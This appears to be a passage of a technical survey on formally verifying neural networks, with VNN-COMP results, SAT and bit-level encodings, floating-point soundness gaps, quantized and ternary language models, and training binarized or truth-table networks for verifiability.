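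The tool α,β-CROWN combines these steps and runs them on a graphics processor, handling many cases at once. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, as SAT solvers do. Its Boolean variables record which ReLUs are active, and when a combination proves impossible, NeuralSAT adds a clause that excludes it.

### Results from the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. A tool gets 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then gets 100 points, and the others get proportionally fewer. The table combines the main rankings from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition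 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Tool | 2025: place | 2025: score out of 1,600 | 2026: place | 2026: score out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,228.4 | 3 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,430.2 | 4 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 5 | 796.4 | 5 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 4 | 987.2 | 6 | 1,055.5 |

Both reports conclude that the best tools run branch and bound with linear bounds on graphics processors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created a newcomer, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

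The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, and therefore 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. When researchers first verified them, individual proofs took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 requirements for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. So verifiers can handle some ReLU networks far larger than any binarized network verified with a SAT solver.

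Here too, a network's size is not a reliable predictor of how hard it is to verify. The *Challenging Certified Training* benchmark uses much smaller image networks that were trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 robustness problems for these networks within 1,000 seconds each. Another benchmark, *ReluSplitter*, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable. The rewritten networks compute the same functions but are harder to verify, which supports the view that unstable neurons are the main source of difficulty.

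The competition also includes binarized networks that recognise traffic signs from real-valued pixels. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 robustness problems and proved none. In 2026, it found 36, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one, and again no tool proved any. These results give little evidence about whether the tools can prove properties of step networks, since almost all of the requirements were false in 2025.

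#### Boolean formulas as a test of ReLU verifiers

Edoardo Manino's *SAT ReLU* benchmark turns Boolean formulas into ReLU networks to test verifiers for mistakes. It contains 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Because the correct answers are known, a verifier's wrong answer is easy to detect. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v ReLU neurons, the same size as in the construction above. One output tests the clauses and the other rejects inputs that are not 0 or 1.

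In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. ACT, NNV and n2v each found an input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved at most one of the others unsatisfiable. PyRAT proved 39 formulas unsatisfiable, up from nine in 2025. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave 14 wrong answers, and an early version of Agate gave 42.

An ordinary SAT solver can easily handle formulas of this size. A ReLU verifier has to recover the Boolean structure from inequalities, so when a network's signals are bits, it is better to give a SAT solver the Boolean formula directly.

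### Sigmoid and tanh

A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so fixing a pattern of bits does not make the network linear. An exact description needs the exponential function. For example, y = σ(z) holds exactly when some number w satisfies

w·eᶻ = 1 and y·(1 + w) = 1

The hyperbolic tangent, another common activation, can be written in terms of the sigmoid as tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Verifying a network with either activation therefore becomes a question about real numbers involving addition, multiplication and exponentials.

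Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such question that has no exponentials, and he asked whether the same is true with exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that it is if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification is decidable for networks with a particular set of smooth and piecewise-smooth activations if and only if real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable. Tarski's problem was still open at the time. For sigmoid and tanh alone, the translation above gives one direction of this equivalence, that an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks exactly.

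When the inputs lie in a bounded region, the obstacle arises only in borderline cases. Suppose the requirement is that the output stays above 0. A computer can calculate the lowest output to any desired accuracy by bounding the sigmoids and splitting the region into smaller parts. If the lowest output is 0.001 or −0.001, the calculation eventually shows whether the requirement holds. It can continue forever without an answer only if the lowest output is exactly 0.

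In practice, verifiers bound a sigmoid with straight lines above and below it, as they do for a ReLU. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines ReLUs and sigmoids in a network that classifies distorted digits. Six tools settled all 72 of its problems in 2026.

### A logic with values between 0 and 1

Boolean logic cannot describe a function with real inputs and outputs, but another logic can. In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and the basic operations are:

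- ¬x = 1 − x
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

When x and y are 0 or 1, these are NOT, OR and AND. (The symbol ⊕ does not mean exclusive or here.)

By McNaughton's theorem, the functions that formulas in this logic can express are exactly the continuous functions from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] that consist of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. Zhang and Bölcskei use the theorem to show that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases can compute exactly the same functions, if the inputs and the output lie between 0 and 1. For rational and real weights, they use two extensions of the logic.

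They also give a method for extracting the formula. First, it replaces each ReLU by one or more clipped ReLUs, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). It then turns each neuron into a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time. If f is the neuron's sum and x is an input with the largest weight, which must be positive, the rule is

σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1)

Finally, it substitutes the formulas into one another in the order of the layers.

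The clipped neuron σ(A + B − C) agrees with the example neuron of Shi and colleagues on all eight 0/1 inputs. Removing A with the rule leaves σ(B − C), which is B ⊙ ¬C, and σ(B − C + 1), which is B ⊕ ¬C. The result is

((B ⊙ ¬C) ⊕ A) ⊙ (B ⊕ ¬C)

On 0/1 inputs, this formula still means that at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. It also matches the neuron exactly on inputs between 0 and 1. For example, when A = 0.5, B = 0.5 and C = 0.2, both give 0.8.

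A SAT solver cannot reason about such formulas by reading ⊕ as OR and ⊙ as AND. The small network with output y = r₁ − 2r₂ corresponds to the formula

(x ⊕ x) ⊙ (¬x ⊕ ¬x)

In Boolean logic this is x ∧ ¬x, which is unsatisfiable. In Łukasiewicz logic, it has the value 1 at x = ½.

The formulas can also be long. Zhang and Bölcskei's rule for a single neuron gives a formula with at most 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For 256 weights of ±1, this limit is 2²⁵⁶ − 1. Following the network's layers gives shorter formulas. In the formula for the small network, x occurs four times. Substituting this formula into itself to describe s copies of the network gives 4ˢ occurrences, while an earlier method that starts from the linear pieces needs at least on the order of 8ˢ. A circuit that computes each intermediate value only once grows in proportion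 to s, but it is about as large as the network.

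## Networks in finite-precision arithmetic

No finite Boolean formula can test whether a real number x is at least 1/3. A computer, however, stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so x has only finitely many possible values. If a program stores x as an integer multiple of 1/256, the test is whether that integer is at least 86, which a comparison of binary numbers decides exactly. Since computers also calculate with logic gates, one could object that any network that runs on a computer is already a Boolean circuit, whatever its activation function.

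Bit-blasting gives an exact Boolean encoding of any neural network that runs in finite-precision arithmetic. It replaces each arithmetic operation with a Boolean circuit that computes it bit by bit. Because computers round intermediate results, bit widths do not grow as they would in exact arithmetic. But the circuits can be very large, and some are hard for solvers to handle for reasons other than size.

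### Quantized neurons

A quantized network computes with numbers of a fixed, small number of bits, often eight. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe one of its neurons as three steps on integers:

1. Compute the weighted sum s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.
2. Drop the last k bits, which gives t = ⌊s/2ᵏ⌋.
3. Output max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, t)), where N is the number of bits in the output.

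If k is 3, all sums from 32 to 39 give 4, and a sum of 40 gives 5. The activation is therefore a step function with 2ᴺ levels, whereas an ordinary ReLU has two linear pieces. A neuron is no longer linear when it is active, so methods based on linear programming become very inefficient.

A property proved for the original network may not hold after the network is quantized. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed a network which satisfies or violates the same specification depending on the precision. That work also found such discrepancies in networks used in practice.

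### How many gates a neuron needs

For a neuron with 256 one-bit inputs and weights of +1 or −1, a circuit only has to count bits (about 1,250 gates) and compare the count with the threshold (a few more).

With 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, the neuron has to multiply each input by its weight. A standard circuit for one product uses 64 AND gates, one for each pair of digits, and 56 adders, eight of which are half adders. This comes to 320 gates per input, or 81,920 for all 256 inputs. Adding the 16-bit products takes another 4,072 full adders, bringing the total to about 102,000 gates. This estimate leaves out signs and the activation function, which add comparatively few gates.

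A trained network's weights are constants, which makes the circuit smaller. If half the bits in each weight are 1, the neuron needs about 41,000 gates. Some weights need even fewer gates. For example, multiplying by 127 takes one subtraction, because 127x = 128x − x.

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a 24-bit significand. Multiplying two significands takes about 3,300 gates. To add the product to the running sum, the circuit must compare the exponents, shift one number so that the digits line up, add, shift the result back and round it. The shift distances depend on the input, so the circuit must handle every possible distance. Multiplication and addition together take roughly 5,000 gates per input, not counting the gates that handle special values such as infinity.

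| Neuron with 256 inputs | Gates | Gates in a layer of 256 such neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of ±1, binary inputs | 1,250 | 320,000 |
| 8-bit constant weights, 8-bit inputs | 41,000 | 10 million |
| 8-bit variable weights, 8-bit inputs | 102,000 | 26 million |
| 32-bit floating point, variable weights | 1.3 million | 330 million |

Constant weights would reduce the floating-point figure to around 750,000 gates per neuron, still about 600 times as many as the binarized neuron needs.

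### Why multipliers are hard for SAT solvers

Suppose a solver has to find two 4-bit numbers a and b whose product is 143, or 10001111 in binary. The last digit of the product is 1, so the last digits of a and b must both be 1. The second digit from the right is also 1, so exactly one of a₁ and b₁, the corresponding digits of a and b, must be 1. Unit propagation stops here, because an XOR constraint determines a variable only when all its other variables have values. The solver has to guess, and a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until much later, when the carries reach the high digits. A solver that could always find such factors in polynomial time would be a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, and none has been published for ordinary computers.

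Each product in a feedforward network has a known weight as one of its factors, so verifying the network does not involve factoring. But the adders still contain XOR gates, and splitting numbers into bits hides simple arithmetic facts. For example, 3x + 5x = 8x is obvious in algebra, but in a bit-blasted formula the left side is a circuit with several rows of carries and the right side is x shifted left by three places. To prove them equal, the solver must relate the carries column by column.

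The way a neuron adds its terms also affects solving time. Henzinger and colleagues note that reordering the sums had already made it possible to verify small quantized networks with bit-level solvers. They added three improvements:

- They calculate the range of each value in advance and remove variables that can have only one value.
- They give each remaining number only as many bits as its range requires. A sum that never exceeds 900 needs ten bits, for instance.
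- They look for calculations that occur more than once at the bit level and encode them only once.

Together, these changes made verification up to a thousand times faster or more than with existing tools.

### Is quantized verification a harder problem?

Henzinger and colleagues also looked for a theoretical reason why tools for quantized networks lag behind those for real-valued ones. They proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. A bit-vector formula applies AND, OR and NOT to the individual bits of numbers, so it can express conditions that linear inequalities cannot, such as that an output must be even.

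The proof starts from statements of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …". Deciding whether such a statement is true is PSPACE-complete. A variable that depends on m earlier "for every" variables needs a truth table with 2ᵐ entries, which the proof stores in a single number 2ᵐ bits wide. Operations on all the digits at once can then check every case. The problem statement stays short because it only has to include the width, and a width of 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits to write.

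Alsmann and colleagues showed that these enormous widths are essential. They distinguish problems in which the network's weights are already in the finite format from problems that give exact weights and separately specify the format for running the network.

| What the problem supplies | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network in exact arithmetic | NP-complete | – |
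| Network that is already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact network and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact network and a floating-point format whose exponent width is constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact network and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |

If the network is already quantized, its weights are as wide as its inputs, so one can guess an input, run the network and check the result, all in polynomial time. If the number format is specified separately, a single input may be exponentially longer than the problem statement. For linear specifications, Alsmann and colleagues argue that a short solution exists whenever any solution does, but this is not guaranteed for bit-vector specifications.

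For fixed-point numbers, polynomial memory is still enough, because a machine can process all the numbers one digit at a time, starting from the lowest. It only has to store the carries, some rounding information and which ReLUs are active. Floating-point addition may first have to shift a number by exponentially many places, and the machine would have to store all the digits in between. The known upper bound is therefore NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions one can guess and check in exponential time. It is not known whether the problem is that hard.

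The extra hardness therefore requires both a bit-level specification and a bit width that is part of the input. An 8-bit network on a particular chip has a fixed bit width, so verifying it is NP-complete, as it is for binarized and ReLU networks. However, NP-completeness ignores polynomial factors, and a formula with 30 times as many gates can easily be too large for a solver to handle.

### Proofs that fail for the program

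Most ReLU verifiers avoid this cost by reasoning about exact real numbers, but the program that runs the network uses floating-point arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the difference with the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. The result is 1 if the program uses 64-bit numbers or subtracts before adding 1. A neuron's sum can therefore depend on the order in which its terms are added. Fast software chooses this order to suit the hardware, and sometimes according to how many inputs it processes together.

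Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find counterexamples to supposedly proved properties. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on integer programming, in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just accepts the network as robust on it. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
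2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to the resulting image until rounding errors tip the network over.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs, using five methods of computing the convolutions that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but make different rounding errors. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is fast but less accurate, was the most vulnerable, with 32 successes in 64 cases.

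Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary does not guarantee safety, even though the attack needs an image that barely passes, especially if an attacker can choose the weights. They built a network with two scores. One is fixed at 10⁻⁷, and the other is the output of a ReLU neuron whose sum is never above 0 in exact arithmetic. The first class should therefore always win, and the verifier CROWN gave that result. In all five implementations, however, rounding errors could raise the second score above 10⁻⁷ and change the answer.

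Szász and colleagues hid larger changes in a network's behaviour by inserting neurons that detect how a computer adds numbers and reverse that behaviour under certain conditions. One of their digit classifiers was right on 98.11% of test images when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but on only 0.11% when it handled one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including versions of the software behind α,β-CROWN, missed the neuron that detects precision and the hardest of the neurons that detect the order of addition.

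Networks without such manipulation appear much safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a verifier that bounds how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes. It accepts an image if the leading score is too far ahead for any allowed change to the image to close the gap. The verifier itself calculates with exact fractions, and its code has a formal proof of correctness. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found no false guarantees for test images at the usual limits on image changes.

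Murray then added a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the output layer cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. But 32-bit numbers close to a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding can erase the small differences between classes. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, Murray found a counterexample within the allowed distance. Similarly altered classifiers had 204 false guarantees for clothing and 370 for colour photographs.

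Murray corrects for rounding error by calculating a separate limit on it for all inputs in the region and requiring the leading score to be ahead by that much more. The resulting verifier takes milliseconds per image and rejected every guarantee that had a counterexample.

Jia and Rinard also suggest quantization as a way to handle floating-point error. If every input to a neuron is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the program's error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum. In a binarized neuron, s₀ and s₁ are both 1, so the sum is an integer. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adds integers without error up to 2²⁴, so with fewer than 16 million inputs, the sum is the same whatever the order of addition.

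### Verifying the code

General-purpose software verifiers take a program as input and follow the rules of its number formats, so they can detect problems that do not exist in exact arithmetic. For example, the SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), should never decrease as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half of the programs satisfied their specifications. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

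| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the errors were false alarms. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it classified faulty programs as safe.

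Some errors came from functions such as the exponential, whose code the tools did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied an implementation, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes without losing many correct answers. Other tools did worse because they had more code to analyse.

Network size was the main obstacle. The collection includes Boolean formulas encoded as ReLU networks, similar to those in VNN-COMP. ESBMC solved all of those with five variables, four with eight, and none with more, whereas the best ReLU verifiers, which assume exact arithmetic, can handle 100 variables. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, incorrect answers fell from ten to zero, but correct answers also fell, from 231 to 114.

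### Floating-point networks as Boolean networks

The gate counts above are for single neurons. Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, proved general bounds for whole floating-point networks, including those with loops. They translate these networks into Boolean networks. A Boolean network is a list of 0/1 variables, each with a rule for its next value, and all the variables change at the same time. For example, with the rules A := B and B := ¬A, the pair (A, B) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0).

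Suppose the neural network has N neurons and L connections, with at most Δ connections at any neuron. Its activation functions consist of at most P pieces, each a polynomial of degree at most Ω, where Ω is at least 2. Let β be the base of the number format, and r the number of digits in the fraction or the exponent, whichever is larger. Then an equivalent Boolean network exists with size

O((NPΩ + L)(r⁴ + r³β + r²β² + rβ³))

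It may need several rounds to reproduce one step of the neural network. The number of rounds, or delay, is

O(log Ω · (log r + log β) + log Δ)

The delay is short because many rules can work in parallel. For instance, adding 256 numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes eight stages.

If the number format and the activation functions are fixed, the bounds simplify to a size of O(N + L) and a delay of O(log Δ). The Boolean network then grows only in proportion to the neural network. But the constant factor seems large, since a single floating-point connection takes an estimated 5,000 gates.

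In the other direction, a Boolean network of size s whose rules have nesting depth d becomes a neural network with O(s) neurons and a delay of O(d). This works with ReLU, sigmoid and many other activation functions, including the identity function, which leaves the neuron's sum unchanged. In exact arithmetic, neurons with this activation could only compute linear functions. With 32-bit numbers, however, rounding can turn two linear operations into a step. Adding 2²⁴ to x and then subtracting it gives 0 if x is between 0 and 1, and 2 if x is above 1 and below 3.

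### Language models with one-bit or ternary weights

Some language models have weights as simple as those of a binarized network. The first version of BitNet, a model design from Microsoft Research, restricted most weights to two values. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version with two billion parameters, whose weights are −1, 0 or +1. This version averaged 54.2 across a range of tests, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a conventional model of similar size. It needed 0.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5.

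The original BitNet used 8-bit activations, as *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025) explains, and the version by Ma and colleagues does too. These models are therefore not binarized networks in the sense used for SAT solving, where activations are single bits. A neuron with ternary weights needs no multiplication, but it has to add 8-bit numbers instead of counting ones. For 256 inputs and no zero weights, that takes about 10,000 gates, eight times as many as with binary inputs.

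The activations also share a scale that depends on the input. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) gives a rule that replaces each activation x with 127x/γ, rounded to an integer, where γ is the largest absolute value among the activations for the same token (a word or part of a word). For example, the activations 0.5, −2 and 1 become 32, −127 and 64. If −2 changes to −4, the other two integers become 16 and 32, even though their own activations have not changed. An exact encoding therefore needs circuits for finding the maximum and for division, and it has to keep γ to restore the scale afterwards.

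Integer activations have an advantage for verification. *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) points out that software can run the model without loss if it rounds the same way as in training. Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition, so this part of the calculation can be identical on different machines.

*BitPrefill* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of bits further by using activations from −7 to 7, which fit into four bits, while a BitNet model processes its prompt. This makes prompt processing about 1.4 times as fast as with 16-bit arithmetic. The original method is still used for generating text. Even with 4-bit activations, the sums are 32-bit integers, which the program rescales to 16-bit floating-point numbers for the next step. A neuron with 256 4-bit inputs would need about 5,000 gates for its sum, four times as many as with binary inputs.

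Eight-bit activations also remain in use. In *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions*, Ando and Nakashima (2026) run BitNet on hardware that multiplies 4-bit numbers. They keep the 8-bit activations and split each one into two parts.

For a model with two billion ternary weights, adding 8-bit activations takes up to 80 billion gates per token, at five gates per bit. The attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, also multiply activations by each other, so neither factor is a constant. By comparison, the largest formula that Narodytska and colleagues gave to a SAT solver had about 12 million clauses.

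## Training or converting networks into Boolean form

The size of a network's formula depends largely on choices its designers make before training. They can train a network whose signals are single bits, or pick an architecture whose formula stays short. They can also convert an ordinary network after training, but the conversion usually changes the function it computes.

### Training through a step

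Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how changing each weight affects the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails with a step activation because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. If a small change to a weight moves a neuron's sum from 0.43 to 0.42, the neuron still outputs 1 and the loss stays the same, so the slope doesn't show which way to move the weight.

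The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which applies the step when calculating the output but ignores it when calculating the slope. Courbariaux and colleagues trained their binarized networks this way. For each weight, training updates a real number w, but the network computes with its sign b, and only b is kept after training.

Suppose a neuron's sum is b·x, the input x is 1 and the target is −1. With the loss (bx + 1)², the slope with respect to b is 2x(bx + 1). Each update subtracts 0.01 times this slope from w.

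| Update | w | b = sign(w) | Loss | Slope with respect to b | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | +1 | 4 | 4 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.03 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |

The true slope with respect to w is 0 in every row, because a tiny change to w does not change its sign. The estimator uses the slope with respect to b instead, so w accumulates small changes until its sign flips.

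Activations need the same treatment. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an extra training layer that limits each neuron's sum to between −1 and 1 before the sign step. The layer's slope is 1 between these limits and 0 outside them, so the training signal passes back through a neuron with a sum of 0.3 but not through one with a sum of 5. The layer never changes the sign of a sum, so it can be removed after training.

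The estimator is not guaranteed to work. It uses the slope of a different function from the one the network computes, so an update can increase the loss.

The alternative is to train with sigmoids and replace them with steps afterwards, as Shi and colleagues did for their digit networks. A sigmoid outputs at least ½ exactly when its sum is at least 0, so a neuron given the same inputs makes the same decision before and after the replacement. But later neurons receive different inputs, because the earlier ones now output only 0 or 1. Suppose two hidden neurons output 0.55 each, and the next neuron has a threshold of 1.5. Their total is 1.1 with sigmoids, which is below the threshold, but 2 with steps, which is above it. The replacement does little harm if most sums are far from 0, where the sigmoid's output is close to the step's (a sum of 6 gives 0.998), but accuracy still has to be measured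 again on the step network.

### The accuracy cost

*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original binarized design correctly classified 27.9% of test images on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. XnorNet (Rastegari and colleagues, 2016) reached 44.2%, compared with about 57% for the same architecture with real-valued weights and activations. *Truth Table Net* reports about 70 to 75% for later binarized networks. On CIFAR-10, it lists a binarized network with 91% accuracy, while good conventional networks reach about 95%.

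Many of these networks are binary only in part, which affects the encoding in different ways:

- **First layer.** XnorNet keeps real-valued arithmetic in its first layer. An exact encoding then has to bit-blast that layer or combine the SAT solver with linear inequalities.
- **Last layer.** XnorNet's last layer is real-valued too. Comparing two classes then takes a weighted sum instead of a count, which is manageable because it happens only at the end.
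- **Shortcuts.** Bi-Real Net, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018, carries real-valued sums past the sign activations to the next block. The signals between blocks are no longer bits, so the encoding needs multi-bit adders throughout the network.

Truth Table Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests how much a floating-point first layer matters. One version with such a layer reaches 84.63%, while a version without it, but with filters of the same input size, reaches 70.75%.

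The published accuracy of "binary" networks is a poor guide to the accuracy of networks that a SAT solver can handle. Jia and Rinard verified CIFAR-10 networks that they had also trained for robustness, and these networks classified between 35% and 55% of the test images correctly.

### Binarized networks with short formulas

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues looked for the features of a binarized network that slow down a SAT solver. One is that every weight is +1 or −1, so each neuron's constraint includes every input from the previous layer and needs a long sequential counter to encode.

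Another is that the solver often cannot infer anything from a neuron whose output is unknown. Take the neuron

v ⇔ (¬a + ¬b + c ≥ 2)

and suppose that a is 1. If v is known to be 1, then b must be 0 and c must be 1. If v is unknown, every combination of b and c is still possible, and the solver has to guess.

Narodytska and colleagues shorten the constraints by the usual method of setting small weights to 0, using a threshold of 0.03 or 0.04 on the real-valued copy of the weights. They do this in every forward pass, so the remaining weights can adapt during training. In their example, a neuron's weights change from 1, −1 and 1 to 1, 0 and 0, which reduces its constraint to a single literal.

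Training can reduce guessing during verification by making neurons more likely to keep the same output for all allowed changes to an image. The method calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's sum and adds the term −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1, which lowers the loss. The neuron's output is then constant, so a fixed bit can replace its whole constraint. On average, this method fixed the outputs of about 40% of the neurons.

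The tested networks had 1,100 hidden neurons. The table shows the results on MNIST, with formulas for changes of up to five grey levels per pixel. The L1 penalty is a standard term added to the loss to push weights towards 0.

| Training | Nonzero weights | Test accuracy | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binarized | 623,000 | 96.5% | – | – |
| With zero weights | 32,000 | 96.4% | 63,000 | 224,000 |
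| With zero weights, stabilized | 32,000 | 95.9% | 42,000 | 146,000 |
| With zero weights and L1 penalty | 20,000 | 96.0% | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| With zero weights and L1 penalty, stabilized | 20,000 | 95.2% | 11,000 | 33,000 |

Generating the formula for the ordinary network usually exceeded the 10-gigabyte memory limit. The group's 2017 networks needed about 5 million clauses on average, even though they had less than half as many hidden neurons.

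Across three image collections, the SAT solver settled at least 95% of the robustness problems within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Approximate counting also became practical, finishing within ten minutes on about 80% of the problems that had a counterexample.

A network that is easier to verify is not necessarily more robust. With changes of up to five grey levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 MNIST images on the network with the L1 penalty, and for 43 after stabilization.

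### Filters small enough to tabulate

Truth Table Net uses no counting constraints in its filters. Each filter reads at most 16 bits and outputs one bit, so after training one can run it on every possible input (at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536) and store the results as a truth table, which takes less than a millisecond. A standard minimization algorithm then turns the table into an equivalent CNF formula, which is the shortest possible for filters with up to 12 inputs and compact for those with 13 to 16.

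A filter's internal arithmetic can be real-valued because only its truth table is used after training. The filter contains two small convolutions with a ReLU between them and a step at the end, and training uses the straight-through estimator. Unlike a single step neuron, a filter can compute functions such as XOR.

Benamira and colleagues give an example with four inputs. The first convolution applies four filters to (x₀, x₁, x₂) and again to (x₁, x₂, x₃). The filters have weights (10, −1, 3), (6, −5, 4), (4, 4, −3) and (4, 4, 3). The second convolution multiplies the four ReLU outputs at the first position by −5, 0, 9 and −5, and those at the second position by −5, 4, 0 and 0, then adds the eight products.

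For the input 0001, the first position gives only zeros. At the second position, the sums are 3, 4, −3 and 3, and the ReLU changes them to 3, 4, 0 and 3. The total is −15 + 16 = 1, so the filter outputs 1. For each of the other 15 inputs, the total is 0 or less, which gives output 0 here. The filter's 20 weights therefore reduce to

¬x₀ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃

Filters with more inputs improve accuracy but have much longer truth tables. On CIFAR-10, with a floating-point first layer and 8-bit weights in the last layer, accuracy rose from 77.5% with 4 inputs per filter to 86.0% with 16 and 89.1% with 24. A table for 24 inputs has almost 17 million rows. With 16 inputs per filter and the same kind of first layer, Truth Table Net reached 41.6% accuracy on ImageNet.

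For verification, Benamira and colleagues used smaller networks with nine inputs per filter and one-bit weights in the last layer. They prepared the images as Jia and Rinard did, whose results appear in the last two columns.

| Images | Allowed change | Truth Table Net: accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time | Jia and Rinard: verified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.33% | 95.12% | 0.012 s | 91.68% | 0.11 s |
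| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.43% | 66.24% | 0.065 s | 77.59% | 0.12 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 s | 30.49% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 s | 22.55% | 0.18 s |

Truth Table Net did better for small changes and worse for large ones. It was faster in every row, even though it used a general-purpose solver and Jia and Rinard had written their own. The verified networks were again much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best versions of the same architecture.

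### Networks that learn their gates

A more direct approach is to train the circuit itself, as in the differentiable logic gate networks that Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each neuron has two inputs, usually from randomly chosen neurons in the previous layer, and training determines which of the 16 two-input gates it becomes.

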